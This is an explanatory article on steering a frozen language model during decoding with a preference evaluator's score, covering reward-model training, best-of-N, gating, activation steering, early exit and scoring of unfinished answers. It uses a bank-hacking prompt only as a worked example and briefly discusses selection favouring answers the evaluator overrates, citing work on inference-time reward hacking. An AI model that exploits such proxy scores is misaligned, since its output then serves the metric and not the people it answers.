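# Using a Preference Evaluator's Score to Steer a Language Model While It Writes

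## What it means to steer generation by a preference score

A preference evaluator is a learned model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers mostly use such evaluators in training, to adjust a language model's weights before release. The score can also steer a finished model while it writes. A low score partway through an answer can trigger a second attempt at the last sentence, shift the model's internal state, or end the answer there. Researchers class this as inference-time alignment, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes as steering a frozen model during decoding with auxiliary reward signals. Researchers in this area usually call the evaluator a "reward model" and its score a "reward".

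### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network passes the prompt and everything written so far through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a vector of numbers for every token, the hidden state. The last layer's hidden state at the current position, $h_t$, settles what can come next. In the notation of Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ turn $h_t$ into one number per vocabulary entry (the logits), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

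$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens so far, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, meaning the model without any intervention. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The program draws the next token at random from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

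The example used throughout is a prompt from *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) that asks for the best way to hack into someone's bank account and steal from it. One possible answer starts with "Never" and refuses, while another starts with "Hackers" and begins to explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Hackers" has a logit of 2.0, "Never" has a logit of 1.0, and every other token has a logit too low to matter. Softmax then gives "Hackers" a probability of 73% and "Never" 27%. Every later token depends on the first, so a small change at the start can determine the whole answer.

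### Where the score comes from

The evaluator learns from comparisons. Developers draw two answers to the same prompt from a language model and ask a labeller which is better. Such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. A comparison carries no grade for either answer, though, so a statistical model has to supply one. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

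$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula returns $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 labellers in a hundred should prefer the first. A gap of 3.0 would predict 95%, and a gap of zero would predict 50%. This is the same softmax calculation as before, applied to two answers instead of two tokens.

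Training compares that prediction with the labeller's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to that choice. If the labeller picked the answer that scored 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picked the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the optimiser adjusts the scores more strongly, towards the opposite order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

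The evaluator is normally a language model with a small extra layer that reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer and outputs the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this design as the default. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a large example built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Its extra layer reads the hidden state of the end-of-response token.

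The training formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two score functions make identical predictions if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A 2.0 on a cooking question and a 2.0 on a legal question therefore need not indicate equal quality, which makes it awkward to compare scores from different prompts with one fixed threshold.

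The model behind the score is also crude. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that preferences are never circular, that a single scale captures them, and that it doesn't matter who the annotator was. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. For example, the same score has to represent both readers who want brevity and readers who want detail. The score is a proxy for quality, and a developer can check it only by testing how well it ranks pairs that weren't used in training and by looking at downstream results.

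### The aim that the methods share

With a perfect score one would just look for the answer that scores highest. With a proxy, the search needs a brake, and the standard brake is a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the steered model $\pi$ generates. The second is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the steered model favours text that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the text within the range where the evaluator is accurate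 and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. The best distribution is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled to add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

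Suppose the reference model writes answer A, with score 2.0, 1% of the time, and answer B, with score 1.0, 4% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the one-point gap multiplies the odds of A relative to B by 2.7, so B is still about 1.5 times as likely as A. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 7.4 and A becomes more likely. At $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is 55 and A is nearly fourteen times as likely as B. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in the rescaling, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores has no effect.

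Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ answers of a hundred tokens. Writing token by token does not avoid the sum, because the right probability for the next token depends on how well the answer could turn out after it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that calculating this probability requires summing over every continuation of the text so far.

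In theory, rejection sampling can sample exactly from the target distribution. It draws a whole answer from the reference model and keeps it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score any answer could get. But at $\beta = 0.5$, an answer five points below the maximum has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being kept, so practical methods all approximate the target distribution.

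### Best-of-N, and what it lacks

The simplest approximation, best-of-N, draws $N$ complete answers from the reference model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no access to the model's internals, and $N$ is its only setting. Sun and colleagues put practical values of $N$ at 4 to 128, but add that matching the best retrained models may take 1,000 to 60,000. The highest-scoring answer is often one that the evaluator overrates, and a larger $N$ makes this more likely.

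Best-of-N doesn't influence the writing, because the evaluator scores each answer only once it is complete. An answer that goes wrong in its first sentence still runs to the end, and its score is then used only to reject it in favor of a higher-scoring one. Sun and colleagues measured the waste in one case, using 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an evaluator of about 7 billion parameters. Stopping every answer that scored below a certain threshold after 256 tokens would have saved roughly 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. This figure is a best case, because the threshold was set just below the eventual winner's score at that point, which no one knows in advance.

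### The loop and its three actions

The alternative is a loop in which the model writes some text, the evaluator scores the unfinished answer, the program acts on the score, and the model continues. Methods differ mainly in what the program does with the score, but also in how much text the model writes between scores.

For the bank-account prompt, Sun and colleagues obtained a score of 2.92 part-way through the refusal and −1.88 part-way through the explanation. The examples below combine those scores with the invented 27% and 73% from earlier to show the difference.

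*Gating* compares the score with a threshold and either keeps the latest segment, a short run of tokens, or has the model redraw it. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a soft rule in which a segment at or above the threshold always passes, and one below it passes with probability $e^{(\text{score} - \text{threshold})/\beta}$. With a threshold of 0 and $\beta$ of 1, the refusal always passes and the explanation passes 15% of the time. When it doesn't pass, the model redraws the opening from the prompt. Over many runs, explanations fall from 73% of openings to 29%, and each opening takes about 2.6 draws on average.

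*Activation steering* changes the next-token probabilities but not how the program samples from them. The program adds a steering vector $u_t$ to the hidden state, so the next token comes from $\text{softmax}(W(h_t + u_t) + b)$. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "Never" from 1.0 to 2.5 and lowers that of "Hackers" from 2.0 to 1.5. The two probabilities swap, so the chance of getting the refusal on the first draw rises from 27% to 73%. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions is 0.46. The refusal finished with a score of 8.19 and the other answer with −0.50, so if those were the only outcomes, the average score would rise by about 4.0. At $\beta = 1$, that gain is many times the 0.46 penalty in the shared aim.

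*Early exit* stops low-scoring candidates before they are finished, without changing any text. The program writes both answers side by side and stops the second because it scores −1.88 against the first's 2.92. This frees memory and computing time for the remaining candidates. In this example the order stayed the same to the end, but it can change because evaluators are trained on complete answers and can score fragments inaccurately.

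Gating and early exit can only choose among things the reference model already writes. If the reference model opened with a refusal once in 10,000 attempts, a gate looking for refusals would spend most of its time redrawing. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of methods that sample and select. Steering can make rare text common, but for the same reason it can push the model into bad text that it would never have written otherwise. Entesari and colleagues also note that there may be no set of vectors that, added at the last layer, reproduces the ideal distribution $\pi^*$.

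### Two things called early exit

The phrase "early exit" has a second meaning that has little to do with preferences. In the example, a candidate or a line of reasoning ends before it is complete. In much of the engineering literature, the answer runs to its full length, but some tokens skip part of the network. The program applies the output matrix to the hidden state of an intermediate layer, and if the resulting prediction looks settled, it takes the token from there without running the remaining layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) use this second meaning in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* and find that newer models have less computation to skip.

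Both senses can appear in one paper. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) proposes a layer-level method and cites, under the same heading, DEER, which cuts a chain of reasoning short once the model is confident. The two kinds of exit differ in the signals they use as well as in what they save. A layer-level exit normally depends on the model's confidence or, as in Shen and Zou's rule, on how little a layer changed the hidden state, and neither quantity measures whether anyone would like the answer.

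### Vectors fixed in advance and vectors that follow the score

Activation steering is similarly ambiguous. Many steering vectors are computed before the prompt arrives. For example, a developer might take the difference between a model's hidden states on examples with and without some trait, then add that difference at every generation step. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) lists contrastive methods of this type alongside BiPO, which learns its vectors from preference pairs. Even BiPO's vector, once learned, does not adjust to the answer being written. No score is fed back during writing, so there is no feedback loop unless something else, such as a gate that switches the vector on and off, supplies one.

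A responsive vector depends on the score of the current text. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which builds on an earlier method called RE-Control, computes this vector using a value function, a small network that estimates the finished answer's score from the current hidden state. As the model writes, the program computes which change to the hidden state would raise that estimate and nudges the state in that direction.

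Other methods respond more slowly. Entesari and colleagues write a batch of complete answers, score them, adjust the vectors for that prompt, and write another batch, so the scores can only affect later drafts. In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the hidden states, score the resulting samples, and move the noise's average towards the perturbations that scored well. "Steering by a reward" can refer to any of these methods.

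### Why not retrain the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on preferences, optimizes the same objective, score minus a KL penalty, by changing the weights. It requires extra computation once, during training, whereas steering requires it for every answer. It also sets a demanding standard for quality. Chittepu and colleagues tested several inference-time methods using a helpfulness score minus a calibrated penalty for harm. Best-of-N, which chooses among finished answers, struck the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and came close to models fine-tuned on preferences, so steering a model while it writes does not guarantee a better answer than choosing at the end.

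The main reason to leave the weights frozen is that preferences differ between users and change over time. Retraining builds one objective into the weights, and a developer may have to repeat it for each application, user population or change in safety requirements. With a frozen model, two users can share the same weights but use different evaluators, and an operator can replace an evaluator in an afternoon.

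Sometimes the evaluator is also available only through an interface that accepts a text and returns a number. Best-of-N, gating and answer-level exit need only that number. Steering that follows an evaluator's gradient needs access to the evaluator's internals, or a value function trained to imitate it. The draft-to-draft method of Entesari and colleagues needs only scores from the evaluator, but it also needs the hidden states of the writing model, so for most commercial models, only the companies that run them can use it.

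## Scoring an answer that is not finished

Gating, steering and early exit all need a score while the answer is incomplete, but the standard evaluator learns only from complete answers. For a fragment such as "Hackers usually begin by", its score could predict the finished answer's score fairly well or be close to noise.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that an evaluator trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on complete answers may assign any value at all to a partial one. The reason is visible in the loss for a single labelled pair, where $y^w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y^l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

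$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)$$

A preference evaluator is trained on pairs of complete answers, so its loss doesn't include the scores it gives to unfinished ones. If we took an evaluator with the lowest possible loss and changed only its score for the first ten tokens of some answer, the loss would stay the same. By the only standard used in training, the altered evaluator would be just as good. Training on more pairs doesn't help, because those answers are complete too.

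Their example is an evaluator that returns 0 for every unfinished answer and the correct score at the last token. If a program multiplies each candidate token's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the evaluator's score, as an early method called ARGS does, the factor is $e^0 = 1$ for every candidate until the final token. The reference model therefore writes nearly the whole answer unguided, even though the program runs the evaluator on every candidate.

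The theorem describes what the loss permits and doesn't predict what a given evaluator will do. A real evaluator uses the same weights for fragments and complete texts, so training on complete texts also constrains its fragment scores to some extent. On the bank-account prompt, Sun and colleagues' partial scores ranked the two answers correctly. Whether fragment scores are usable therefore has to be measured for each evaluator.

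### Training on prefixes, and the assumption behind it

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to put fragments into the loss. For every length $i$, the developer cuts both answers to their first $i$ tokens and applies the same formula, padding the shorter answer where the lengths differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w_{\le i}) - r(x, y^l_{\le i})\big)$$

These fragments have no labels of their own. People find it hard to compare unfinished texts, and most preference datasets contain no such comparisons, so the method assumes that each fragment has the same label as the answer it came from. If the labeller preferred the refusal, its first token, "Never", counts as better than the explanation's first token, "Hackers", and its first twenty tokens count as better than the explanation's first twenty.

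This can be wrong for a single pair, since a good answer may open badly, but the errors average out over many pairs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that an answer with one opening beats an answer with the other in the preference data. The reported results on three text-generation datasets and two language models are better than those of ARGS and close to those of models fine-tuned on preferences.

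*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average can still rank the wrong opening first, using a dataset of three comparisons. An excellent answer beats a decent one, and the decent one beats each of two bad ones. The excellent answer and both bad ones begin with the same words, so their shared opening wins one of its three comparisons with the decent answer's opening. Training therefore fits a win probability of 1/3, a score gap of −0.69, which ranks the excellent answer's opening below the decent answer's.

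Whether this ranking is a mistake depends on what the model would write next. If the model usually turns the shared opening into one of the bad answers, and nothing steers it away, the low score is fair. If the program will keep steering the model, the score is too low.

### What the score ought to be

The ideal distribution $\pi^*$, which solves the shared aim, settles the matter. To find how often an answer drawn from $\pi^*$ should begin with the tokens $y_{\le t}$, add up its probabilities over every possible completion $c$:

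$$\pi^*(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x) \sum_{c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, y_{\le t})\, e^{r(x,\, y_{\le t} c)/\beta}$$

The sum is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the completions that the reference model would write. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ puts it back on the scale of the score:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(x,\, y_{\le t} c)/\beta} \right]$$

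This quantity is the soft value of the unfinished answer. For a finished answer there is nothing left to average over, and $V$ equals $r$. Dividing the probability of a prefix that includes the next token $v$ by the probability of the prefix without it gives the ideal next-token rule:

$$\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{\le t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\; e^{\left[V(x,\, y_{\le t} v) - V(x,\, y_{\le t})\right]/\beta}$$

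A small example shows how the soft value differs from a plain average. The reference model is equally likely to write token A or token B. After A, the finished answer always scores 1. After B, it scores 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both tokens therefore have a mean score of 1. At $\beta = 1$, A's weight is $e^1 = 2.72$ and B's is $(e^0 + e^2)/2 = 4.19$, so B should get $4.19/(4.19 + 2.72)$, or 61% of the probability. B's soft value is $\log 4.19 = 1.43$, compared with 1.00 for A.

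| $\beta$ | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 51% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 96% |

The soft value approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the best score still reachable as $\beta$ shrinks. In between, the mean plus the variance divided by $2\beta$ is a useful approximation, which gives 1.5 for B at $\beta = 1$.

B's higher soft value is justified because the program keeps steering after B. The same rule then gives the ending that scores 2 a probability of 88%, so steered answers that begin with B average 1.76. If the program steered only the choice between A and B and let the reference model finish alone, B would average 1, the same as A. The soft value would then overrate B, so a program that steers only once should use the mean score instead.

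Common substitutes for the soft value differ in how they score A and B. The mean gives both tokens 1. The prefix-trained evaluator of Rashid and colleagues also scores them equally if the preference data contain the same endings, because an answer that starts with B beats one that starts with A half the time. A maximum over continuations, the preferred target in the 2025 paper, gives B a score of 2.

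Rashid and colleagues argue for the maximum with another small example. One opening leads to a score of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The mean ranks the second opening higher, 4 against 0, although only the first can lead to the best answer. They conclude that a value should not depend on the reference model at all, because the reference model is what needs improving. Like the maximum, the soft value ranks the first opening higher in this example when $\beta$ is below about 3. At $\beta = 1$, it gives the first opening 5.3.

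But the maximum doesn't account for how rare the good continuation is. Suppose an opening leads to a score of 6 once in a million attempts and to 0 otherwise. The maximum is 6, while the soft value at $\beta = 1$ is almost 0, because forcing the model onto that continuation would add a KL penalty much larger than the 6 points gained. This is a reason to keep the reference model in the calculation when a method has the same KL-penalised aim.

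Soft values are also consistent across positions, because the weight $e^{V/\beta}$ of a prefix is the average of the weights of its one-token extensions. Prefix-trained scores lack this consistency. Rashid and colleagues prove that their evaluator implies a separate target distribution for each prefix length, so text generated with it does not follow the distribution of any single fine-tuned model.

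### Sources of the number

The available estimates of the soft value differ in cost and in the access they need.

| Source | Extra computation | Access |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluator | One evaluator pass for each text it scores | The text |
| Value function or probe | A small network on hidden states that already exist | Hidden states |
| Ratio of two models | A second language model running alongside | Token probabilities from both |
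| The model's own verdict | A short extra prompt and one generated token | The probability of that token |

**External evaluators.** The amount of computation depends mostly on how often the program calls the evaluator. Li and colleagues count 5,120 calls per answer for methods that score 40 candidate tokens at each of 128 positions, compared with about 39 for their own method, which scores whole segments. Evaluators usually start out as language models of similar size to the generator, so each call takes about as much computation as generating a token. If the evaluator and generator split text into tokens differently, token-by-token scoring also requires the program to pass plain text between them, and Li and colleagues found that the answers got worse.

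Researchers can also redesign an evaluator to score every possible next token in one pass, much as a language model returns a logit for every vocabulary entry. With this change, Rashid and colleagues cut average generation time on the TLDR summarisation dataset from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds.

**Value functions.** Training the small network that reads the generator's hidden states involves these steps:

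1. Draw complete answers from the reference model for a set of prompts.
2. Score each complete answer with an ordinary evaluator.
3. Record the hidden state at every position.
4. Adjust the network until its output at each position matches a target.

The target determines which quantity the network learns. Controlled Decoding, as Rashid and colleagues describe it, uses the final score as the target at every position. In the earlier example, the target after B is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the mean, 1.

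A method called Value Augmented Sampling uses temporal-difference learning, which takes the target for each position from the network's own output one position later. Only the last position uses the evaluator's score as its target. If every output starts at 0 and the first sampled answer scores 2, the first update raises only the output at the last position. The next pass raises the output at the position before it, and later passes update earlier positions until the output after B settles near 1. Each target is less noisy than a single final score, but it is wrong early in training because it comes from a network that has not learned yet.

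For a maximum, the target is the largest output among the possible next tokens, and B gets 2. For the soft value, the target is $\beta \log$ of the average of $e^{V/\beta}$ over next tokens, and B gets 1.43. Because of the exponential, a few answers that happen to score high can dominate this average. At $\beta = 0.25$, a final score of 8 becomes $e^{32}$, about 80 trillion.

Once trained, the network takes very little compute to run. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a middle layer of 1,024, it has about 4 million weights, or 0.05% of an 8-billion-parameter generator. It is also differentiable, a property that RE-Control and similar steering methods use. But it has learned to predict the final scores of answers written by the reference model. Steering changes how those answers continue, so the predictions become less accurate.

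In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used temporal-difference learning to train a probe, a two-layer network that predicts from the hidden state whether a model will answer a question correctly. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates. They call these coordinates value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that track the value of a stimulus.

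They estimate correctness, mostly on mathematics and science questions, and have not tested open-ended writing, where preference scores matter most. Their estimates are also only modestly accurate before the answer begins. When a question the model went on to answer correctly was paired with one it got wrong, the first got the higher estimate 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Chance is 50%, and using only the question's length gave 62%. Estimates made at the last token of the answer mostly ranked the pair correctly more than 80% of the time.

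To test whether the model uses these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Averaged over layers 2 to 5, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. It was 74.6% after zeroing random neurons and 76.4% after zeroing neurons picked by the same procedure from a probe for next-token prediction. The most damaging of the other controls, which picked neurons by a standard criterion for pruning networks, lowered it to 65.8%. Zeroing the top 1% in layer 2 lowered accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems by 40 points but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

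The paper's abstract calls this causal evidence that the neurons encode reward-related information. The body more cautiously describes the interventions as preliminary, because a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and the selected ones might just be coordinates with unusually large activations. The experiment shows that the model needs these coordinates for reasoning, but not that it uses them to estimate value. Zeroing a coordinate that many computations share would also ruin a long derivation, and would do less damage to a one-line factual answer, where errors have less room to accumulate. A sharper test, which the paper leaves to future work, would raise and lower the activations and check whether the model behaves as if its chances of success had changed.

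**The ratio of two models.** Preference training leaves a score behind in the model itself. Rearranging the ideal next-token rule gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{\le t})} = V(x, y_{\le t} v) - V(x, y_{\le t})$$

so if training had reached the optimum, the log-ratio between the trained model and its predecessor would equal the change in soft value that each token brings. In the A and B example, the prompt alone has a soft value of 1.24. B raises it by 0.19, and $\log(0.607/0.5)$ is also 0.19. Adding up the log-ratios so far gives the soft value of the unfinished answer, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt.

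*Alignment-Aware Decoding*, by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), runs a model trained with direct preference optimization next to the version from before that training and picks the token for which this ratio is highest. Choosing from all tokens this way produces broken text, because the ratio is least reliable for improbable tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand has a log-ratio of 2.3, so it would be picked over a word that the grammar requires and that both models give a probability near one, since that word's log-ratio is near zero. The method therefore chooses only among tokens whose probability under the trained model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

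With that filter, the method beat best-of-2, which needs similar computation, in all 24 combinations of four Llama and Qwen models with six preference datasets. An evaluator acting as judge preferred the method's answers in 59% to 95% of comparisons, with the narrowest margins on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. These results support using the ratio to choose the next token, but they don't measure how well the running total predicts the quality of the finished answer.

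**Self-evaluation.** The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model whether its text is good and use the probability of "Yes". Small models do this poorly without help. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used in this way picked the better of two complete answers 50% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for evaluators, which is the same as chance. Its accuracy rose to 77% after the researchers inserted average attention activations computed from at most 130 labelled examples. GPT-4o, tested for reference, reached 88%. Asking a model to state its confidence works no better. When Xu and colleagues asked four small models to rate their chance of success before answering, the ratings separated later successes from later failures 52% of the time.

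The model can also be asked whether starting over would do better than continuing the current draft. Redrawing and early stopping need this comparison, and the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores doesn't affect it because both sides concern the same prompt. In terms of soft values, it compares the unfinished answer with the prompt alone. In the A and B example, the prompt has a soft value of 1.24, so a restart looks slightly better after A (1.00) and worse after B (1.43). A developer can create training labels for this estimate without human labeling by drawing several answers to a prompt, cutting one short, and recording whether its finished version outscored the others.

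Xu and colleagues compared several of these sources on MATH500 problems. At each paragraph break, a model wrote four candidate continuations, and they used a score to choose one. Their own score came from a probe trained to predict how much a paragraph had changed the chance of a correct answer. Averaged over three models, choosing by this score led to 72.3% correct answers. The model's own estimate of whether a candidate was right led to 67.3%, a random choice to 66.1%, and the log-ratio of probabilities under a model trained by reinforcement learning and its base model to 63.5%.

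The probe had some advantages, since it had trained on mathematics problems with known outcomes and the figures come from its best layer. Differences of a few points are also weak evidence, because random picking beat ordinary greedy decoding by almost five. Still, the log-ratio's poor result suggests that a formula that is exact at the optimum may not describe real training runs well.

### Where to cut the text

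An external evaluator's accuracy on fragments depends heavily on where the fragment ends. A text that stops in the middle of a phrase looks unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, while a text that stops after a complete thought could pass for a short answer. Li and colleagues therefore let the generator's own uncertainty choose the cuts. Before each token, the program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution:

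$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If $H(t)$ reaches a threshold, the previous token ends the segment. The rationale is that entropy is usually low in the middle of a phrase and high at the first word of a new one. Their thresholds were 3.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.0 for a Mistral model of the same size, which correspond to about 20 and about 7 equally likely tokens, respectively. They recommend a threshold that divides each answer into 5 to 10 segments, and they end any segment that grows too long, for example past 32 tokens. Calculating the entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

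A test on HH-RLHF with the Llama model compared how accurately different schemes tell preferred answers from rejected ones using partial text. Scoring entropy-based segments with an ordinary evaluator came closest to the evaluator's accuracy on complete answers. It beat two published schemes, one that asks the model to judge itself and one that weights the likelihoods of a preference-trained model. The same test on UltraFeedback, a second preference dataset, had the same outcome.

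The correlation between the score of a partial answer and the score of the complete one was markedly higher for entropy-based segments than for fixed-length segments. It strengthened as the partial answer grew from a quarter to three quarters of the full length. With a suitable threshold, rejected answers also had low partial scores. This matters for a gate that accepts or rejects partial answers by score, because it would let through a bad opening that scored high.

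The theorem shows that training on complete answers does not guarantee sensible scores on fragments, but in these measurements the evaluator still gave sensible scores at well-chosen stopping points. Li and colleagues also treat its scores at those points as approximations to a value function. The correlation only partly supports this, because scores can rise and fall with the final result and still be several points too low.

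Entropy itself may not be necessary. In a test with the Mistral model, cutting at every full stop gave slightly better answers than cutting by entropy, with average GPT-4 ratings of 7.80 against 7.66 out of 10. It needed 39 evaluator calls per answer instead of 29, and 880 generator calls instead of 568, probably because sentences are longer than entropy-based segments and each rejected one wastes more text. Both rules end segments at natural breaks, which seems to be what matters for scoring. A developer without access to token probabilities can therefore use punctuation instead, and the main drawback is slower generation.

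The entropy rule works less well when several prompts are processed together, because the published code cuts all the answers in a batch at the same moment, based on their average entropy. Many cuts therefore fall in the wrong place. With four prompts at a time, the average evaluator score dropped from 12.17 to 9.74, although GPT-4's ratings fell only from 7.66 to 7.48.

### Calibrating the score by position

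Even a score that ranks fragments well can't be compared directly across positions in the answer. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes score higher on average, in a roughly linear trend. A fixed threshold would therefore reject good openings and accept mediocre endings, so their gate raises its threshold as the answer grows.

Training on prefixes doesn't remove this problem. The loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ compares only fragments of the same length, so adding 3 to every score at position 50 would leave the loss unchanged. Score levels at different positions are therefore as arbitrary as score levels for different prompts.

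A developer can estimate the correction from ordinary samples. The program draws complete answers from the reference model on a set-aside group of prompts, scores each answer at every segment boundary and at the end, and groups the partial scores by the number of tokens written. Within each group, a linear regression predicts the final score from the partial score. The grouping uses tokens written rather than the fraction of the answer completed because the final length is unknown while the model is still writing.

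Suppose, with invented numbers, that final scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0. At 32 tokens, partial scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and their correlation with the final score is 0.5. The regression slope is $0.5 \times 2.0/1.0 = 1.0$, so the predicted final score is the partial score plus 2.0. At 96 tokens, partial scores average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.8, and their correlation with the final score is 0.9. The slope is again 1.0, but the predicted final score is the partial score plus 0.5. A partial score of 2.0 therefore predicts an above-average final score of 4.0 at 32 tokens, but a below-average 2.5 at 96 tokens.

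The regression also gives the standard deviation of the prediction error, which is $2.0\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} = 1.73$ at 32 tokens and $2.0\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} = 0.87$ at 96. A rule that stops or redraws an answer can therefore require a wider margin early on, when a low score often recovers.

Only part of the error variance in these predictions should count toward a soft value. If steering continues, the real spread of ways the answer could continue justifies a bonus, but the evaluator's error in scoring the fragment does not. Adding the whole error variance divided by $2\beta$ would include both, and at $\beta = 1$ it would add 1.5 points at 32 tokens and 0.4 at 96. To separate them, the developer has to finish the same fragment several times and measure how much the final scores vary. Without that measurement, it is safer to use the plain prediction.

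Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero across prompts, so comparing them between prompts needs a separate correction. The cleanest is to subtract the average score of a few reference answers to the same prompt, but this requires writing those answers. Subtracting the evaluator's score for the prompt alone takes less work, and Li and colleagues use that score to help set their starting threshold. But a prompt with no answer counts as an unfinished answer of length zero, so the theorem applies to it too.

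A program needs the full calibration if it applies a threshold or compares drafts of different lengths. If it only picks the best of several candidates at the same position for the same prompt, any correction with a positive slope leaves their order unchanged. The regression was fitted to text from the reference model. Steering favours fragments that the evaluator overrates, and for those fragments the original regression predicts final scores that are too high. Once steering is running, the developer should therefore collect steered answers and fit the regression again.

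## Gating: accepting or redrawing text by its score

Li and colleagues' gating method, CARDS (cascade reward sampling), has every part a gate needs except a limit on the number of redraws.

### One pass through the loop

1. The reference model draws a segment, which ends where the model becomes uncertain about the next token.
2. The evaluator scores the prompt and the whole answer so far, including the new segment. Call this score $r$.
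3. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the segment if the number is below $e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}$, where $\tau$ is the current threshold.
4. If the segment fails, the program deletes it and returns to step 1.

Segments at or above the threshold always pass, and below it $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of passing falls.

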